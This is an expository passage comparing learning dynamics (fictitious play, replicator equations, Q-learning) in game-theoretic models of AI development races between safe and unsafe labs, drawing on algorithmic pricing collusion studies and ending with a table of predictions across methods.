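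These companies calculate well but have no foresight, because each treats its rival's behaviour as fixed. Suppose both start at 6 Safe to 4 Unsafe, and one of them realises how the other learns. It could play Safe anyway. After three races its rival's record would stand at 9 to 4, or 69 percent Safe, and the rival would switch to Safe. Over those three races the company would get about 65 less in total than if it had played Unsafe. Once both play Safe, it would get 59 a race instead of 27.2, so it would make up the loss within three more races.

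Fictitious play also requires a record of past choices, so it suits a series of similar contests, such as successive model releases, better than a race for a prize that can be won only once. In a single race, it could instead represent a calculation that each company makes before choosing, but the result would then depend entirely on an imagined record.

### Why the tipping point is the same as for imitation

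At p = 0.6, Safe has the higher expected payoff when the recorded share of safe play is above 68 percent. The replicator equation has the same tipping share, because it and fictitious play compare the same two payoffs. With only two strategies, the share of safe play can only go up or down, and both methods move it towards the strategy with the higher expected payoff. Golman and Page (2009) state in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* that, in symmetric two-strategy games generally, the methods reach the same equilibrium from the same starting point and differ only in how long they take.

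Their result applies to a single population, or to two companies that start with the same beliefs. If the companies start with different beliefs, the methods can disagree even in the worked game. Suppose A's past record is 6 safe and 4 unsafe, and B's is 8 safe and 2 unsafe. A plays Safe because B's record is above the tipping point, while B plays Unsafe because A's is below it. After two races, both records are 8 safe and 4 unsafe, or 67 percent safe. This is just below the tipping point, so both play Unsafe from then on.

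The companies can also be replaced with two large groups that race only against each other. If 60 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B are safe at the start, both groups end up entirely safe under the replicator equation. This happens because imitation responds to how much better a plan is, whereas fictitious play responds only to which plan is better. At the start, a company in group A earns 3.9 more by being safe, and one in group B earns 2.5 more by being unsafe. Group A also has a more even mix of plans, which speeds up copying. Its safe share passes 68 percent while group B's is still about 78 percent, and after that both groups become safer.

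### How a third or fourth strategy can separate the methods

When there are more than two strategies, the methods can give different results even from the same starting point. A population can move towards one strategy for a while and then turn towards another, and the route it takes affects where it ends up.

Golman and Page show this with a stag hunt that has two extra actions. In the version below, the numbers are the payoffs of the action on the left.

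| | Against self-reliant | Against cooperator | Against predator | Against naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-reliant** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Cooperator** | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| **Predator** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Naive** | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to be self-reliant, and another for everyone to cooperate. Being naive is strictly dominated, and once nobody is naive, being a predator is strictly dominated too.

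Suppose a quarter of the population starts with each action. The expected payoffs are 2 for self-reliance, 3.5 for cooperation, 25 for predation and −25 for naivety. Under fictitious play, players start with an imagined record of one observation of each action, and everyone chooses predation for about 46 rounds. Naive play then makes up only one fiftieth of the record, so the expected payoff from predation is no higher than from self-reliance. Cooperation is equally rare in the record, and its expected payoff is only 1.2. Everyone therefore switches to self-reliance and keeps choosing it.

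Under the replicator equation, cooperation grows from the start because its payoff of 3.5 is above the population average of about 1.4. It keeps growing until everyone cooperates, so each person ends up with a payoff of 11 instead of 2. Golman and Page prove that as the rewards for cooperation and predation increase, the two methods lead to different equilibria from almost every starting mix. They prove the same for a family of games with three actions, although they admit those games are unlikely to arise in practice.

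A modeller might reasonably remove the naive action before solving this game, since no rational player would choose it. But that would change the prediction of fictitious play, because with both extra actions gone, an even split between the remaining two leads to cooperation. Including plainly bad strategies in a race model can therefore affect its predictions.

Castro (2016), in *Learning by replicator and best-response*, gives conditions that limit this disagreement. Under them, both methods reach every stable equilibrium in pure strategies from some shared range of starting points, though that range may be small. But *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* finds that in some coordination games, adding even a small amount of a second learning rule changes which equilibrium a population reaches. If some AI labs copy the most successful rival and others copy more gradually, solving the game separately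 under each rule might not show how the labs would behave together.

### When learning settles

The most dependable result is that strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by changing strategy alone, are stable under nearly all learning dynamics, as Golman and Page report. If the others' strategies change slightly, each player's equilibrium strategy is still the best one, because a slight change can't outweigh the definite loss from switching. Any rule that moves players towards better options will therefore bring them back to the equilibrium.

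*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) describes a partial converse. For several standard classes of learning rules, only strict equilibria are stable in this strong sense, meaning that play returns after any small disturbance. The worked game's third equilibrium, at p = 0.6, where both companies choose at random, is not strict, and a small disturbance sends play away from it.

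A stable equilibrium isn't necessarily likely to be reached, or good for the players. Mutual unsafety is stable at p = 0.9, even though very few starting points lead to it, and at p = 0.4, even though both companies would prefer mutual safety. For equilibria in which players randomise, So and Ma find a more favourable result. If such an equilibrium meets their weaker stability condition, there is no way to make every player better off, ignoring any part of a player's payoff that the player's own choice can't affect.

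Fictitious play and the replicator equation also give broadly the same result for strictly dominated strategies, which die out. In fictitious play, a dominated strategy is not a best response to any record, so nobody chooses it and its share of the record shrinks towards zero. Under the replicator equation, its growth rate is always lower than that of the strategy that dominates it, by at least some fixed margin, so the ratio of its share to the dominating strategy's share falls exponentially.

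Some other learning rules let dominated strategies survive. Under imitation with mutation, players keep trying these strategies at random. Dominated strategies can also survive without mutation if players switch to any strategy that earns more than the current average and play keeps cycling, since a slightly dominated strategy may earn more than average for part of each cycle.

For fictitious play itself, researchers have proved convergence in several classes of games:

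- **Zero-sum games.** Julia Robinson proved this in 1951. van Strien (2024), in *Dynamics of Learning and Iterated Games*, gives a continuous-time argument that tracks how much the two players together could gain by best-responding to each other's record. In a zero-sum game this total falls steadily towards zero, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.
- **Potential games.** In these games, a single function rises whenever any player makes a change that benefits that player. Players who each pursue their own payoff are then all climbing the same hill, so they can't go round in circles.
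- **Two-by-two games.** Best responses can fit together in only a few ways when each player has two actions. Either someone has a dominant action, or there are two equilibria without random choices, or the best responses form a loop. In a loop, the players have the same best responses as in some zero-sum game, so Robinson's result applies.

The worked game is a potential game at every p. At p = 0.6, one potential function equals 10.4 when both companies are safe, 21.8 when both are unsafe, and 0 when they differ. The two positive values are what a company would lose if it alone deviated from that equilibrium. The equilibrium with the higher potential is risk-dominant, and imitation with rare mutations selects it. Fictitious play can reach either equilibrium, depending on where it starts. At p = 0.9, the potential is 46.8 for mutual safety and 1.4 for mutual unsafety, so mutual safety is risk-dominant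 instead.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. According to Cloud and colleagues, Robinson's proof guarantees that in a zero-sum game with m actions for one player and n for the other, the possible gain from exploiting a player's record shrinks at least as fast as t raised to the power −1/(m + n − 2), where t is the number of rounds. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds when each player has two actions, and 262,144 times as many when each has ten. Play often converges faster than the guarantee, but an equilibrium that took this long to reach would be of little use for understanding an AI race.

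The recorded frequencies can also converge without behaviour settling. Suppose a regulator wants to inspect a lab only if the lab is cutting corners, and the lab wants to cut corners only if nobody is inspecting. Under fictitious play, the recorded frequencies approach the equilibrium, but the lab keeps switching between careful and careless work. Under the replicator equation, the current shares keep circling the equilibrium. Adding a regulator to a race model can therefore make the methods disagree when they wouldn't disagree about the race alone.

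### When learning cycles or misses the equilibrium

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in a game with only three actions for each player. Suppose A and B each choose a number from 1 to 3, where 1 comes after 3. A scores a point by matching B, and B scores a point by choosing the number after A's. When both choose 1, B wants to move to 2. A then wants to follow, after which B wants to move to 3, and so on without end. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

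In van Strien's solution, play cycles through these six combinations, and each spell lasts about 47 percent longer than the one before. The latest spell therefore always accounts for about 32 percent of the history, so the recorded frequencies never settle. One player or the other scores a point in every round of the cycle, whereas at the equilibrium their combined score would average only two thirds of a point per round. With slightly different payoffs, play can become chaotic instead of cycling.

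A race could have a similar structure if the leading lab gains by copying its rival's research approach while the rival gains by switching to a new one. An equilibrium in such a model would be a poor forecast of what either lab does.

Van Strien shows that fictitious play in continuous time still leads to no regret, meaning that, on average, neither player would have done better by sticking to one action against the same moves by its rival. But *Disc Game Dynamics* notes that patterns of play can satisfy the no-regret condition even if they consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. Fictitious play avoids those patterns because it never chooses a dominated strategy, but a proof that a learning rule has no regret doesn't rule them out.

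*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves the impossibility result mentioned earlier, that no process of independent learning always reaches a Nash equilibrium. The result concerns uncoupled rules, in which a player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. This is a natural assumption for AI labs, which know what they want but can only guess how much a rival values winning or fears an accident. For the kind of rule the paper studies, the result holds even among games with only one equilibrium.

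The theorem does not rule out every form of search. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that random experimentation with memory of the last two periods is enough to reach an equilibrium in pure strategies in any game that has one. For example, a company could repeat its plan if neither company changed plans between the last two races and its own plan was a best response, and otherwise choose its plan by tossing a coin. Two companies using this rule in the worked game would eventually reach an equilibrium by chance and stay there.

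But at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, they would be equally likely to end up safe or unsafe. The rule depends only on whether a plan is a best response, so the large difference in payoffs at p = 0.9 has no effect. A proof that learning reaches equilibrium may therefore not settle the most important prediction, which is whether they end up safe or unsafe.

*Evolutionary dynamics may eliminate all strategies used in correlated equilibrium* (Viossat, 2009) shows that a game with a single strict equilibrium can still have some of these problems. The paper adds a fourth strategy to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. With one suitable set of payoffs, rock, paper and scissors each earn −0.3 against an even mix of the three, while the fourth strategy earns −0.2. When everyone plays rock, however, rock earns 0 and the fourth strategy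 still earns −0.2.

In Viossat's game, which adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play the fourth strategy, and it is strict. But if play starts close to the rock-paper-scissors cycle, most of the population plays just one of those three strategies at almost any time, and the fourth does worse than average. It dies out, leaving only strategies that no equilibrium uses, not even a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal. Viossat proves that the fourth strategy dies out under replicator, best-response and several other dynamics, and that small changes to the payoffs don't prevent it.

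Viossat's result is consistent with the stability of strict equilibria, which concerns only nearby starting points. It shows that a modeller can't assume an industry starting farther away will reach an equilibrium just because it is the only one.

### Races with a continuous choice of safety

Some race models let developers choose from a range of safety levels or research shares. In *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of a strict equilibrium to this setting. They call an equilibrium robust if it remains an equilibrium after any small change in how payoffs respond to players' actions. They prove that robust equilibria are, with high probability, stable and attracting under a wide family of learning rules, even when players receive noisy information.

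Robust equilibria lie at extreme points of the range of choices, where moving inwards causes a definite loss. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with no information, complete safety is such an equilibrium when μ/(en) is above 1. When μ/(en) is below 1, teams choose partial safety, and any small change in the payoffs would change the level they choose. Learning might still lead teams close to that level, but the guarantee of Lotidis and colleagues does not apply.

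### A test for race models

For models with a short list of plans and a payoff for every pairing, these results suggest a way to judge, before running simulations, whether the choice of method is likely to matter.

A useful first check is whether unsafe play is dominant. If it strictly dominates every other plan, one-shot Nash and fictitious play both predict it, and so does the replicator equation as long as there are some unsafe companies for others to imitate. The main exception is imitation among very few companies, which can drift away from a dominant plan.

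If no plan is dominant, a strict equilibrium will still hold under most methods once play is close to it. If an equilibrium is not strict because another plan does equally well, imitators can drift towards that plan, and the result of fictitious play may depend on how players break ties.

When a model has several strict equilibria, the methods may all converge and still give different outcomes. A forecast from such a model therefore needs some evidence about what companies currently do and what they expect of each other.

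The final check is whether best responses can cycle, and one tool for this is the preference graph. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) uses it to study the replicator equation. Each point in the graph is a combination of plans, and an arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player would gain by making that change alone. A sink equilibrium is a group of points that can all be reached from one another by following arrows, with no arrow leaving the group. In the worked game at p = 0.6, the sinks are mutual safety and mutual unsafety. Shapley's game has a single sink, the loop of six combinations.

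An attractor of the replicator equation is a minimal set of states that draws in play from nearby, and every attractor contains at least one sink. Researchers had conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one, but Biggar and Papadimitriou give counterexamples. The conjecture does hold when every sink is a single combination of plans, as in many simple race models.

The graph describes separate players, so it can miss cycles in a single population. In Viossat's game, the graph's only sink is the strict equilibrium, even though imitation can cycle forever. To detect such cycles, one should also find the plan that does best against a population in which everyone follows the same plan, then the plan that does best when everyone follows that one, and so on until the chain stops or repeats. In Viossat's game, the chain runs from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

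The table applies the test to the worked game, including a version with the two conditional plans that Fernández Domingos and Han add.

| Version | Dominant plan | Strict equilibria | Can best responses cycle? | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans, p = 0.4 | Always Unsafe | Both unsafe | No | Strong |
| Two plans, p = 0.6 | None | Both safe; both unsafe | No | Play settles, but the outcome depends on the method and starting point |
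| Two plans, p = 0.9 | None | Both safe; both unsafe | No | Most starting points lead to safety |
| Four plans, p = 0.9 | None | None | Yes, through a tie | Uncertain |

Ties matter in the four-plan version. Fernández Domingos and Han report that Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium at p = 0.9. But Always Safe earns 59 against Conditionally Safe, the same as Conditionally Safe earns against itself, because neither plan ever starts an unsafe exchange. Imitators can therefore drift from Conditionally Safe towards Always Safe without lowering their payoff.

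Once Always Safe makes up more than about 24 percent of such a population, Conditionally Antisocial Safe earns more than 59. It plays Unsafe once, gains half a step, and beats every Always Safe rival at little risk. If it becomes common, Conditionally Safe does best again, because it earns an expected 22.4 against a Conditionally Antisocial Safe company, whereas another Conditionally Antisocial Safe company would earn 6.8. Under strong selection, Fernández Domingos and Han's imitation process still favours Conditionally Safe in the long run, but the equilibrium analysis alone does not show how a safe industry could lose the companies that protect it.

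## Multi-agent reinforcement learning

A company that uses fictitious play knows its own payoffs, but in multi-agent reinforcement learning each company has to discover even those by trial and error while its rivals do the same.

A search found no AI race model solved with multi-agent reinforcement learning, so the evidence is by analogy. The nearest match is *InvestESG* (2024), which simulates corporate spending on climate measures as a social dilemma. In its standard version, five companies and three investors each learn separately to maximise their own rewards. Economists have studied this kind of learning in much more detail in price competition, where firms also do better if they all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others.

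### Independent Q-learning, step by step

Q-learning is the method that most of the pricing studies use. The learner keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate how much each action is worth in each situation. If companies in the worked game can only choose between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, there is one situation, the start of the race, and the table holds two numbers. After each race, the company revises the number for the plan it used:

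new estimate = old estimate + α(reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Suppose p = 0.6, α = 0.1 and both estimates start at 40. If a company plays Always Unsafe against a safe rival and avoids a setback, it earns 121.6 in a race of average length, and its estimate for that plan rises to 48.2. If it suffers a setback, it earns nothing and the estimate falls to 36. Either way, its estimate for Always Safe stays at 40, because it learned nothing about that plan.

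A company that always chose the plan with the higher estimate might give up on the better one after a single piece of bad luck, so the learner also has to explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Boltzmann exploration is more graded, because it makes bad mistakes rarer than slight ones. With two plans, the chance of choosing Always Safe is

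1/(1 + exp(−(estimate for Safe − estimate for Unsafe)/T)).

T is the exploration temperature. If the estimate for Safe is 10 higher than the estimate for the alternative, the company chooses Safe 73 percent of the time at T = 10 and almost always at T = 1. The effect of a given T depends on the size of the payoffs, as does the effect of selection intensity in imitation models.

A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state while gradually exploring less. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that this guarantee no longer holds when the learner's rivals are also learning.

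Suppose a company has raced a safe rival many times and correctly values Always Safe at 59. The rival then switches to Always Unsafe, which reduces the true value to 5.4. The company can find this out only by continuing to play Safe. At α = 0.1, its estimate takes nine more races to drop below 27.2, the average that Always Unsafe would now earn. By then the rival may have changed again. *Mathematics of multi-agent learning systems* (Wang, Fu and Chen, 2024) gives an example from a repeated donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players adapt to each other and neither gains in the long run.

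### Replicator dynamics with a taste for variety

Although individual learners are erratic, their average behaviour can follow a simple equation. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive it by letting each learner average its rewards over many plays before making a very small update. They then work out how the choice probabilities change as the Q-values do. For two identical companies that both play Safe with probability x, the result is, apart from the units of time,

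dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(S − U) − T ln(x/(1 − x))].

As before, S and U are the expected payoffs of Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Without the last term, this is the replicator equation. The last term favours whichever plan the company is using less, and it grows without limit as a plan becomes rare, so no plan can die out. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets the extra term as mutation in a population or as exploration by a learner.

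Play comes to rest when the expression in square brackets is zero, which means that

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(S − U)/T)).

This is a quantal response equilibrium. Each company chooses the better plan more often, but not always, and it responds to payoffs that reflect its rival's mistakes.

The link with the replicator equation helps answer one objection to imitation models, that there are too few leading AI labs to form a population. Nicole, Sollich and Galla (2018), in *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas*, treat each player's mind as a population of competing ideas about how to act, in which ideas that have worked well displace the others. An equation for a large population can therefore also describe two companies. In this version of the equation, the push towards variety is stronger when players respond weakly to past success or forget it quickly.

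Exploration also stops some of the cycling that other methods produce. In the inspection example from the discussion of fictitious play, the lab's and regulator's strategies cycle under the replicator equation. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that with any fixed amount of Boltzmann exploration, play always converges in games where two players have two actions each.

The proof applies to the averaged equation, not to every run of the algorithm. Kianercy and Galstyan point out that a learner rarely updates its estimate of an action it rarely takes, and their equation requires a correction for this. The equation also assumes that learners have no memory of earlier moves.

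### The worked game at p = 0.6

At p = 0.6, S − U equals 32.16x − 21.8, so the rest points solve

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(32.16x − 21.8)/T)).

| Temperature T | Stable unsafe outcome | Tipping point | Stable safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% safe | 68% safe | 100% safe |
| 1 | Almost 0% safe | 70.5% safe | 99.997% safe |
| 3 | 0.07% safe | 82% safe | 95% safe |
| 10 | 16% safe | None | None |

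With little exploration, the rest points are close to the game's three Nash equilibria, and the middle one is unstable. As exploration (T) rises, each company has to allow for more unsafe play by its rival, which makes safety less attractive. Companies can still settle at about 89 percent safe play just below T = 3.26, but just above it that outcome no longer exists, and safe play falls to about 0.1 percent.

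At a temperature of T = 10, the companies play Safe 16 percent of the time, as experiments or errors rather than because they have become more cautious. When the rival does the same, Always Safe earns 13.9 on average and Always Unsafe earns 30.6. A report of "16 percent safe" would be easy to misread if it omitted the temperature.

So a setting of the algorithm has removed an equilibrium without any change in the payoffs or the list of plans. At p = 0.9, exploration instead removes the unsafe outcome once T is above about 0.22. At T = 1, a simulation could therefore settle on either outcome at p = 0.6 but only on safety at p = 0.9. Kianercy and Galstyan find that in most such coordination games, the outcome that remains under heavy exploration is near the risk-dominant equilibrium.

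Many simulations begin with heavy exploration and reduce it gradually. At very high T, companies choose almost evenly between the two plans. At p = 0.6, Unsafe is the better response to an even split, so no rest point lies at 50 percent at any temperature, and play stays on the unsafe side if T falls slowly enough. By the same argument, play ends in safety when p is above 0.66, which is also the cutoff for imitation in a large population. The two cutoffs match because T falls slowly. Companies that began with strong beliefs and explored little could end up at either equilibrium.

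A temporary change in exploration can therefore have permanent effects. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proposes using this to move an industry away from a wasteful technology. Taxing all payoffs at the same rate has the same effect on behaviour as raising T. A high enough tax removes the wasteful equilibrium, and the industry stays with the better technology after the tax ends. In the worked game, a temporary tax would help an unsafe industry at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.6 it could push a safe industry into unsafe work and leave it there.

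Exploration can even create a stable outcome that matches no Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan show that this can happen when one player has a dominant action and the two players explore at different rates. Suppose that in the RAND race to AGI, with its prizes of 100 and 20, one country puts the loss from catastrophic risk at 50 and the other puts it at 10. The second country does better by accelerating, whatever the first does, and the first then does better by accelerating too, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to accelerate. But if the second explores at T = 30 and the first hardly explores at all, there is also a stable outcome in which the first nearly always holds back. In that outcome the second holds back 42 percent of the time, just above the 40 percent threshold at which restraint becomes worthwhile for the first.

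### When learners remember moves or track the race

So far, each company has chosen one plan for the whole race. If it can choose again each round, its table needs a row for every situation it can tell apart. In the worked game, a learner that remembers only the last round needs five rows, one for the first round and one for each of the four combinations of moves the two companies could have made in the last round.

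The update rule also changes, because an action now affects which situation comes next:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α(reward + δ × highest estimate in the next situation)

Here δ is the weight on the future. A company that is punished for playing Unsafe can now learn to associate the punishment with that move. This makes retaliation possible but doesn't guarantee that the learners will discover it.

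Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study learners with a one-round memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each learner has 16 possible strategies. Three of them can form an equilibrium when both players use the same one: always defecting, a grim trigger, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates after a round in which both made the same move and defects otherwise. Meylahn and Schäfer keep exploration constant because, they argue, real systems must keep adapting. Play therefore never settles permanently, so they measure the share of time the learners spend on each strategy.

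They find that learners can spend most of that time playing cooperative strategies. An equilibrium lasts longer when the best action's estimated value is well above the alternative's, because a few unlucky rewards are then less likely to reverse their ranking. A rule based on this gap predicts fairly accurately where cooperation stops dominating. This finding differs from a claim that the learners converge on cooperation, and it may better suit an industry that keeps changing.

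The state in Fudenberg and Koh's model consists of positions in the race, which a learner cannot work out from the last move alone. In the worked game, a learner would need to track the round and how many Unsafe rounds each company had played, since these determine both the lead and the risk of a setback. The first nine rounds alone contain 285 such situations, so the learner would have 570 estimates to learn instead of two.

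Adding them also changes what a safe result would mean, because once companies can choose again each round, no threat can keep both companies choosing safety throughout at p = 0.6 or p = 0.9. If two simulated learners with this much information settled on safety in every round, at least one of them would be missing a profitable move. Pricing researchers have argued for several years over whether similar missed moves explain their results.

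### The pricing experiments

Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so it distinguished 225 situations and kept 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. At first the algorithms chose prices at random, and the rate of random choices then fell towards zero. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions. A session ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took 850,000 periods on average at intermediate settings.

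Across the settings tested, average profits were 70 to 90 percent of the way from the one-shot Nash level to the monopoly level. In the main experiment, the figure was 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The algorithms were not programmed to cooperate and could not communicate. Algorithms without memory earned only slightly more than the one-shot Nash level.

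To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm then cut its price too, and both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish each other for undercutting.

However, the learned strategies were not always equilibria. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm played a best response to the other along the path they followed. Subgame perfection requires best responses in every situation, and the strategies very rarely met that condition.

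### Punishment or failed learning

High prices alone don't prove that anything deters undercutting. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Other researchers had found high prices even among algorithms with no memory, which cannot retaliate.

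The 2023 paper traces that result to how the algorithms explored. Those researchers had set all the initial profit estimates far too high. An algorithm that starts this way tries each price, earns less than it estimated, and moves on to another until its estimates are realistic. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, memoryless algorithms that explored this way settled on high prices, while those that explored at random almost always ended one step above cost. Algorithms with memory that explored at random charged high prices only if they gave enough weight to future profits, as genuine collusion would require.

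In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) describe another route to spurious collusion, which they call spontaneous coupling. When algorithms are slow to learn the value of the competitive action, their linked estimates can make joint restraint look better than it is, even if no algorithm punishes another for competing. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that researchers still use "algorithmic collusion" for at least three different phenomena.

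*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that failed learning can produce high prices even when algorithms remember past prices. If every firm happens to keep charging the high price during exploration, none learns that undercutting would be profitable, and they continue charging it after exploration ends. This happens with positive probability, for which the paper calculates a lower bound. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so chance determines which price the firms settle on. But other tables of learned values produce a grim-trigger strategy, which is subgame-perfect if firms care enough about the future. The theory therefore allows both genuine and spurious collusion, and only tests on the trained algorithms can show which has occurred.

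Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough tests so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched learning off and examined the strategies. They found the original pattern again. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival nearly always cut its price too, and the initial cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

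A one-period cut is only one way to deviate. Because the rival's strategy was now fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best possible plan against it, which raised an algorithm's profits by 17.5 percent on average. Both algorithms were already earning as much as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The researchers reconcile this with the earlier finding of frequent equilibrium play by arguing that Calvano and colleagues checked single departures from the usual path, whereas the best plan may keep deviating.

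The algorithms also responded to price rises much as they did to undercuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut prices in 960 pairs. This alone is weak evidence against an enforced agreement, because a grim trigger also punishes price rises. Calvano and colleagues had made that point in reply to an earlier finding of this kind, though they found the behaviour puzzling. The stronger evidence is that in 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same long-run pattern. Prices would have recovered after any disturbance, so their recovery doesn't show that the algorithms were enforcing an agreement.

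Cooperation also broke down when the algorithms changed partners. On a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together averaged 0.67, while algorithms from different pairs averaged 0.13 when matched with each other. When the algorithms played an opponent programmed to cooperate until undercut and then retaliate forever, 77 percent of them undercut it within four periods.

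*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the opposite view, that trained Q-learners have an implicit code of punishments, and proposes to prevent collusion by dismantling that code. But it bases this view on Calvano and colleagues' experiments, which showed the same pattern that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced and reinterpreted. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of the best deviation is the stronger evidence, because a threat that leaves a profitable way to cheat doesn't fully deter cheating. The calculation doesn't show that retaliation has no effect, since the simplest form of undercutting still fails. Their audit also covers only one kind of market and one simple algorithm, so it leaves open whether more advanced learners would develop real threats.

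The two explanations would lead to different forecasts for an AI race. If simulated labs work safely because each would retaliate against racing, safety should survive some experimentation by a rival. If they work safely because neither has learned that racing is advantageous, a new entrant or a retrained system could end the safe behavior.

Simulated agents learn from hundreds of thousands of attempts at the same race, which an AI lab does not get. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) regards Q-learning as too slow to learn in real markets, and instead gives human participants an algorithm already trained in simulation. Reinforcement learning is therefore a more natural model of automated agents trained in advance than of a board of directors deciding how fast to build its next AI system.

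### Training against past opponents

Algorithms that train with one partner can become too specialised to it, and population-based training tries to avoid this. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares three training schemes for a turbine controller and an adversary that feeds it false readings. In the first, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary. In the second, it trains against all earlier adversaries, picked at random with equal probability. In the third, the controller and adversary learn at the same time.

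A learner that trains only against the latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, because its newest strategy may lose to one it no longer practises against. Keeping the old opponents makes this less likely. If each new strategy is a best response to the whole collection, the process closely resembles fictitious play, with stored strategies in place of the record of past actions. The search ends when no new strategy can improve on the existing mixture.

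The controller and its adversary play a zero-sum game, in which fictitious play always approaches equilibrium. Races can have several equilibria, and a collection of past opponents doesn't remove the problem of choosing between them. In the worked game at p = 0.6, the mix of strategies in the first collection would determine the outcome, as the starting record does in fictitious play.

### What a simulated race should report

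These results suggest a minimum that a simulated race should report before anyone treats it as evidence about AI developers.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Random seeds, and results for every run | Chica and colleagues prove that chance during exploration can decide the outcome. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms settled on one identical, constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. |
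| Exploration rule, its schedule and the starting estimates | In the worked game at p = 0.6, the safe outcome disappears above T = 3.26. In the pricing game, high starting estimates produced high prices without punishment. |
| Memory, and what each agent can observe | Agents that cannot observe past moves or race position cannot respond to them. |
| Number of available actions | With training time held fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices fell from 0.64 to 0.23 on their scale as the number of possible prices rose from 15 to 200. |
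| Training length and stopping rule | In five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their strategies were stable, the average gain from the best deviation was 10.4 percent instead of 17.5. |
| What each agent could still gain by deviating | Stable behaviour can leave profitable moves undiscovered. |

A researcher can measure the last item by freezing the other agents' strategies and calculating, or training, a best response to them. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) uses NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium. When both companies in the worked game play Safe 16 percent of the time at T = 10, each could gain about 2.6 by always playing Unsafe, so NashConv is about 5.3. If a researcher can only train a best response, failing to find an improvement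 is weaker evidence that none exists, because the training may have failed.

Two checks from the pricing audit would also suit a simulated race. One pairs agents from separate training runs, and the other compares trained agents with agents whose strategies are random. In the audit, prices returned to their earlier level after 99 percent of forced deviations by trained pairs, but also after 70 percent of those by random pairs. Much of what looked like a learned response therefore required no learning. Pham and colleagues recommend similar care with language models, and test them on the rules and payoffs before interpreting how the models play.

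NashConv can't show which equilibrium the agents reached, because at p = 0.6 it is zero whether both companies are always safe or always unsafe. Researchers should also report how often each outcome occurred from different starting points.

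## One race game under every method, compared with people and language models

When players can choose only Always Safe or Always Unsafe, the worked game has one equilibrium at p = 0.1 and two strict equilibria at each of p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. The methods agree at p = 0.1 but differ at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9.

| Method | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash | Both unsafe | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both safe, or both unsafe |
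| Subgame-perfect and Markov perfect, with one decision per company | Both unsafe | Both safe, or both unsafe | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| Replicator dynamics | All unsafe, if any company starts unsafe | All safe if more than 68% start safe, otherwise all unsafe | All safe if more than 3% start safe, otherwise all unsafe |
| Imitation among 100 companies (β = 0.01, rare mutation) | Unsafe nearly all the time | All safe 0.2% of the time | Safe nearly all the time |
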